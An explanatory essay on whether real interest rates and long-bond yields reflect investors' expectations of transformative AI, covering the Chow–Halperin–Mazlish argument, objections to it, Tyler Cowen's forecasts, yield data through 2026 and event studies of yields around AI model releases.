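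A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The essay's example is LTPZ, a fund of long inflation-linked Treasury bonds with a duration of 20. If real rates rose by 3 points, roughly the effect of Cotra's timelines, this rule gives a loss of 3 × 20 = 60%. The rule overstates large falls. A single payment due in twenty years would lose about 44% of its value if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

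All privately held Treasury bonds had an average duration of about 4, so the same rise would cut their value by 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years to maturity account for slightly more than half of that sensitivity. If only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1 trillion, the amount Chow and colleagues think investors would be passing up.

Collecting it is harder, because yields can fall before they rise, which could force a short seller to give up early. Borrowing the shares also costs money. One reader who looked into shorting LTPZ found that a broker had been charging between 4% and 6.44% a year to lend them. Long real yields have risen since January 2023, so a short position in long inflation-linked bonds has gained before costs, but far less than 60%.

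### A bet that pays too late

A forum writer called Jakob thinks that a well-informed investor would not make this bet at all. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will make everyone either dead or extremely rich, and then reasons as follows:

1. Real rates could rise because ordinary people save less, or because investors bet that rates will rise.
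2. Saving less would work only if tens of millions of people did it. The world's balance sheets add up to at least $500 trillion, and not even a billionaire can consume enough to make a difference.
3. The bet is worth making only if the investor can enjoy the profit. Once AI has arrived, money has little or no value to anyone.
4. The investor must therefore cash in earlier, which requires rates to rise before AI arrives. They will do so only if a great many people come to expect AI and save less, with enough time left for the investor to spend the winnings.

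Jakob illustrates the problem with a machine that pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody should pay for it on that day. A buyer the day before would therefore have nobody to sell it to. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worthless today, even if everyone knows exactly what it will pay. Jakob concludes that interest rates resemble a poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe more than the verdict of the best-informed investors.

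Chow and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out every bet against a mispriced asset, because anyone who makes such a bet believes that others have missed the mispricing and has to wait for the price to correct.

But most such bets don't depend on other people changing their minds. The owner of an undervalued company collects its dividends even if nobody else ever notices how good it is. Someone who shorts a thirty-year bond because of AI does need others to change their minds, because by the time transformative AI arrives, the money is useless. The reply therefore answers the complaint that too few traders understand AI, since that is true of any neglected idea, but it doesn't answer Jakob's objection.

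A better answer is that other investors might come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance of AI within ten years, with the same odds every year, including after the ten years. If other investors come to agree in three years, there is an 81% chance that AI has not yet arrived, and the investor can then expect about fourteen more years to enjoy the profit. The bet is well worth making in that case, but not if the others come to agree only a few weeks before AI arrives. Chow and colleagues accept that someone who expects an overnight takeover by AI, and who also doubts that other investors would foresee it, has a reason not to bet.

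Jakob's starting assumption is also extreme, as Jakob later acknowledged, because many investors who expect AI soon think their savings will still matter afterwards. Those investors would value the profit from the bet, but they would also have less reason to stop saving, so expecting AI would raise real rates by less.

### The case for borrowing

Chow and colleagues' second proposal is that philanthropists who expect AI soon should borrow while real rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. This doesn't depend on market expectations changing. Suppose the real interest rate is zero and you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If you borrow $10 today, you will repay only $5 on average, by your own estimate, because nobody will collect the debt if humanity is extinct. Borrowing is attractive until the real rate reaches 100%.

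Jakob's objection doesn't apply to borrowing to spend now, because the benefit comes first and the repayment comes later. If enough people borrowed this way, they would also push up real rates. But few people can borrow on terms close to the US Treasury's. For most households, the only cheap long-term loan is a mortgage, which they have to repay in full if the world doesn't end.

The gain from saving less may also be too small to bother with. One reader worked out an example in which someone with log utility has $5 million to spend over fifty years at a real interest rate of zero. Without any threat, the best plan is to spend $100,000 a year. With a 50% chance that the world will end in five years, the best plan is $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterwards. Yet this change raises expected well-being by less than half a percent, and a modest borrowing cost would cancel the benefit.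 People who take the danger seriously could therefore reasonably leave their savings alone, and their fear would then have no effect on bond yields.

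## What has Cowen said about AI and real rates, and what have rates done since 2023?

In *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, a January 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen shared the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. He called them "favorite thinkers of mine" but did not assess the argument or their companion piece about his law. He later gave his own views, which changed over time.

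### From "I simply do not know" to a bold prediction

Cowen first addressed the question himself in July 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* He described the standard account, in which AI raises productivity, which raises the return on capital and therefore real rates, but said he was "less convinced". He argued that when an innovation is truly fundamental, the idea spreads and the owners of capital get only a small part of the gains. "Was Gutenberg a billionaire?" he asked. Real returns also seem to have fallen over the centuries despite bursts of high productivity such as the 1920s. He did not know whether that long decline would outweigh a boost from AI.

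The Gutenberg point is a good objection to the standard account, but it hardly weakens Chow and colleagues' argument, which relies on consumption smoothing. That argument works whether printers or readers get the gains. If cheap AI makes most people richer, most people have less reason to save.

Cowen was more confident that AI would increase the variation in relative prices. Tutoring and medical diagnosis might become very cheap while other prices did not change, and people who distrust AI might miss the savings for a generation. Suppose a bond pays 5% and consumer prices rise by an average of 3% a year, so the real rate is 2%. If a family uses AI tutors and diagnosis, its own costs might rise by only 1%, making its real rate 4%. A family that avoids AI and faces 5% inflation would have a real rate of zero.

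Inflation-linked bonds don't solve this problem, because they compensate every holder for the same average basket of goods. Chow and colleagues recommend them to correct for bad measurement, which works as long as most people's costs rise at about the average rate. Cowen expected AI to make that less true.

Writing for Bloomberg in March 2024, Cowen made the "bold prediction" that real rates would rise for a considerable time. He contrasted this with the conventional view that rates fall as societies grow richer, because lending becomes safer and there is more wealth to lend.

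His main reason was capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chip factories, data centres and power plants. Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, already needed the equivalent of several large nuclear power plants to meet projected demand. Cowen expected the spending to spread well beyond computing. If AI made desalination cheap, for example, developers would build on dry land in Nevada or Saudi Arabia that is now unusable. He thought artificial general intelligence would resemble the arrival of billions of new workers and could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP. He did not expect savings to keep pace, at least at first, because ageing societies are spending what they have accumulated.

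His second reason was that AI would make capital more productive and so raise real rates, an argument he had doubted eight months earlier. He did not explain how this fit with his Gutenberg example. The two positions are compatible if an inventor's share of the gains differs from the return on building another data centre, but Cowen didn't draw that distinction.

At the end of the column, Cowen called his prediction "more a guess than a prediction". In Marginal Revolution's *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* he repeated that the reversal would last several decades, until AI had created enough wealth to replenish savings and bring rates down again.

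In January 2025, Marginal Revolution carried Decker's argument that new goods could make people save more, so that rates would fall as AI approached. Cowen had predicted the opposite, and the post includes no comment for or against Decker's argument.

### Did Cowen break his own law?

Taken literally, Cowen's Third Law means his own forecast that real rates will rise is wrong, because the forecast is a proposition about real rates. If the law is only a warning to expect large errors, Cowen followed it by calling his forecast a guess.

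His favourite evidence for the law is that heavy government borrowing failed to raise real rates. This is more of a problem for his 2024 prediction, which relies on the theory that heavy borrowing does raise them, with technology companies as the borrowers. Cowen could reply that conditions have changed because older societies now save less. But many economists cite ageing populations as a reason real rates fell, so ageing would have to have lowered rates earlier and be raising them now.

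In 2022 Cowen thought the long decline in real rates was the one thing anyone could safely say about them, but two years later he was forecasting that it would reverse. Half of his case for the reversal is productivity, yet also in 2024 he illustrated the law with a paper by Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, who doubt that productivity drives real rates over long periods.

### Borrowing more and saving less

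The real rate rises for different reasons in Cowen's account and in the 2023 essay. In the essay, consumption smoothing reduces the supply of loans, while in Cowen's account firms borrow more in order to build, which increases the demand for loans.

Halperin explained how investment demand affects real rates in a podcast interview recorded on 31 March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In the simplest textbook model, savers will lend any amount at the rate given by the Ramsey rule, so more borrowing by firms doesn't raise the rate. Investment demand affects the rate only if savers need a higher return to lend more. Halperin considers that realistic, and thought that borrowing by companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI was "probably" pushing up rates already. He mentioned a recent Meta bond of about $27 billion, which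 he understood to be the largest investment-grade bond ever sold.

A company will borrow to build a data centre if it expects customers for the computing power. It does not have to expect economic growth of 30% a year, and it would have little reason to build if it expected human extinction. Heavy borrowing can therefore raise real rates even if almost nobody expects transformative AI, which makes it harder to infer beliefs about AI from yields.

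In principle, Sumner's rule helps show whether people are saving less or firms are borrowing more, since investment falls in the first case and grows in the second. But both can happen at once, and an investment boom could hide a fall in people's willingness to save.

The effect on long-term rates also depends on how long investors expect the boom to last. If data-centre construction raised short-term real rates by one percentage point for ten years, the thirty-year rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. It would rise a lot only if investors expected the boom to last for decades, as Cowen does.

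### Yields since 2022

Cowen's guess has been right about the direction so far. The average yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds rose from 2.09% in March 2024, when he made the guess, to 2.73% in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, available on FRED. The table adds two later readings, a Treasury auction result from *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) and a market yield from *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026).

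| Date | US thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| December 2022 (monthly average) | 1.40% |
| October 2023 (monthly average) | 2.48% |
| September 2024 (monthly average) | 1.93% |
| May 2025 (monthly average) | 2.62% |
| May 2026 (monthly average) | 2.73% |
| 20 August 2026 (auction) | 2.97% |
| 24 September 2026 | about 2.95% |

The yield probably stayed near 3% in the autumn. The nominal thirty-year yield reached 5.66% on 5 October and had fallen back to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.95% on 3 December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

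No thirty-year inflation-linked Treasury bond had sold at such a high yield since October 2001, when one sold at 3.465%. The Treasury then stopped issuing them until 2010, so there are no auctions to compare from more than eight of the years in between. The 2001 sale shows that real yields can exceed 3% without any expectation of transformative AI.

The yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 1.1 points higher by May 2026 and about 1.35 points higher by late September. In Chow and colleagues' spreadsheet model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points. The rise to May matches that figure, but the match alone does not show that investors now expect transformative AI with 20% probability.

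But the same model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. If we compare that rate with the level of the yield in May 2026, instead of looking at how much the yield has changed, investors gave transformative AI no chance. The two readings differ because they rest on different assumptions, both implausible. The first assumes that nothing except AI has changed since 2022, and the second assumes that the model gets everything except AI right.

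The timing also doesn't fit an AI explanation. The monthly average rose by 1.1 percentage points between December 2022 and October 2023, fell by half a point over the next eleven months and then climbed back. The net rise from October 2023 to May 2026 was only a quarter of a point, although AI systems improved a lot in that period. If yields reflected beliefs about AI, investors must have done most of their updating in the first ten months.

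### Other reasons for the rise

Other factors also pushed yields up in 2026. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* reports jumps in inflation-linked yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US-Iran war. Enna attributes most of the year's rise to the war's effect on inflation and to growing government and corporate borrowing. In late September the nominal thirty-year yield passed 5.61%, its highest since 2002. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed this to worries about inflation, a heavy supply of corporate debt and the prospect of tighter Federal Reserve policy.

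Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes high real rates to expansionary fiscal policy, slowing growth and less credible policymaking. Under the Ramsey rule, slower growth should lower the real rate. If this diagnosis is right, rates rose even though investors expected slower growth.

Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in ten-year yields since late February had also appeared in inflation-linked yields. The gap between nominal and inflation-linked thirty-year yields, a rough measure of expected inflation, had stayed at about 2.2% to 2.3% for two years when Enna wrote. Although payments on inflation-linked bonds already rise with prices, inflation can still raise their yields indirectly if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with higher short-term rates.

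Monetary policy probably explains only part of the rise at thirty years. The same bond sold at a real yield of 2.473% in February and 2.973% in August, a rise of half a percentage point. For monetary policy alone to produce that, investors would have had to expect short-term real rates to be five points higher for three years. Most of the increase must have come from something they expected to last longer, or from a higher risk premium. Possible causes include government deficits, borrowing for data centres and faster growth from AI. Their effects can't be separated using the yield alone, because it combines them all.

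Governments can also push the other way. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and thirty-year yields briefly fell by about nine basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

### Halperin's reading in 2026

When Halperin gave his interview in March 2026, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%. He acknowledged that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but thought it was far below what we would see if markets shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. He said the rate had risen 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, "probably because of monetary policy", though he also allowed some role for data-centre borrowing. Because this is a thirty-year rate, the monetary policy explanation faces the difficulty about short-term rates just described.

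Halperin described the argument as a simple gut check. Growth of 30% a year, or even 10%, would raise interest rates unmistakably. Growth of 5% would be astounding by recent standards, but he thought it would be hard to detect from rates. So if investors expected AI to double US economic growth, his method might not detect it.

Halperin doesn't think the people spending tens of billions of dollars on AI must be heading for a crash. He thinks AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s, with a much larger acceleration perhaps twenty years away. He also has a better answer than he had in 2023 to the complaint that traders never think about AI. In February 2026, an essay by Citrini that imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer spending went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin doubted the essay's economics but took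 the episode as a sign of how far ahead markets look. However, the episode concerned shares, and thirty-year bond yields may respond to different investors.

### What happens when a new model comes out?

One way to separate AI's effect on yields from other causes is to look at how yields change around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, did this for fifteen release dates of major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They compared US Treasury yields fifteen trading days before each release with yields fifteen trading days after it. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same two years to see how often chance alone would produce a change as large.

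They found that long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. The fall began about seven trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access, and it lasted to the end of the window. For thirty-year bonds, about 2.5% of the random draws produced a change as large. With a window of five days on each side, that share was 12%, too high to rule out chance.

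The fall in yields was surprising, because yields should have risen if a new model made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the typical release made investors expect slower growth, or think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. They call these extremes "doom" and "bliss", and both have the same effect on bond prices in their model.

If the whole change came from extreme outcomes, the average release lowered their annual probability by 0.13 percentage points. If it all came from growth and σ is 1, expected growth fell by 0.13 percentage points. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but the effect should grow with maturity, because errors about the growth rate compound. The declines were similar at all the longer maturities, so Andrews and Farboodi rule this explanation out.

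These effects are large. Over fifteen releases, the yearly chance of doom or bliss would have fallen by 2 percentage points, so it must have started at 2% or more. Bond buyers demand roughly that much extra yield, so AI would have accounted for more than the entire real yield of early 2023, about 1.5%. The thirty-year real yield rose by 0.9 points between January 2023 and December 2024, so other influences must have outweighed all the declines in yields around releases.

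Andrews and Farboodi tested several alternative explanations. Yields did not move in the same way around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, or technology companies' conferences and earnings. They also considered whether AI had made the US government look less likely to default by raising expected tax revenue. That should have widened the gap between corporate and government yields, but the gap did not widen.

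The windows are still long for this kind of study. Thirty trading days is about six weeks, long enough to include a monthly inflation report and usually a Federal Reserve meeting. Averaging removes the effects of such news only if there are many separate events, and here there were few. Three of the fifteen releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, while the monthly average of the thirty-year real yield was falling from 2.48% in October to 1.95% in December. Their windows overlap, so parts of one large fall count two or three times. Medians limit the influence of any single event and gave similar results, but they don't make overlapping events independent.

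Even if nothing else affected yields around a model release, their movement would reflect only how the release changed investors' expectations. Yields could fall if investors had hoped for a better model, even if they took transformative AI very seriously. This method also leaves out news that arrives gradually between releases.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds a result that is harder to explain. He extended the sample to 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, of which 24 were closed (the developer keeps the model's internals secret) and 23 were open-weight (anyone can download and modify the model). Using his main method, which allows for overlapping windows, he found that yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases, as before, but rose by about 10 around open ones. The combined effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. The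 pattern was similar but weaker for inflation-linked bonds.

If yields respond to progress in AI, open and closed model releases should push them in the same direction, because the technology is much the same. Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around both. Björkegren found no sign that the quality of the model or the nationality of an open model's developer explained the difference in yields. That difference held up better in his tests than the rise in yields around open releases did by itself.

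Investors may think open models spread the gains from AI more widely, which would give more people a reason to save less. Or firms may borrow to run open models on their own computers, which would raise yields in the way Cowen described. But the release dates may coincide with other news, and 47 releases in three years are too few to rule that out.
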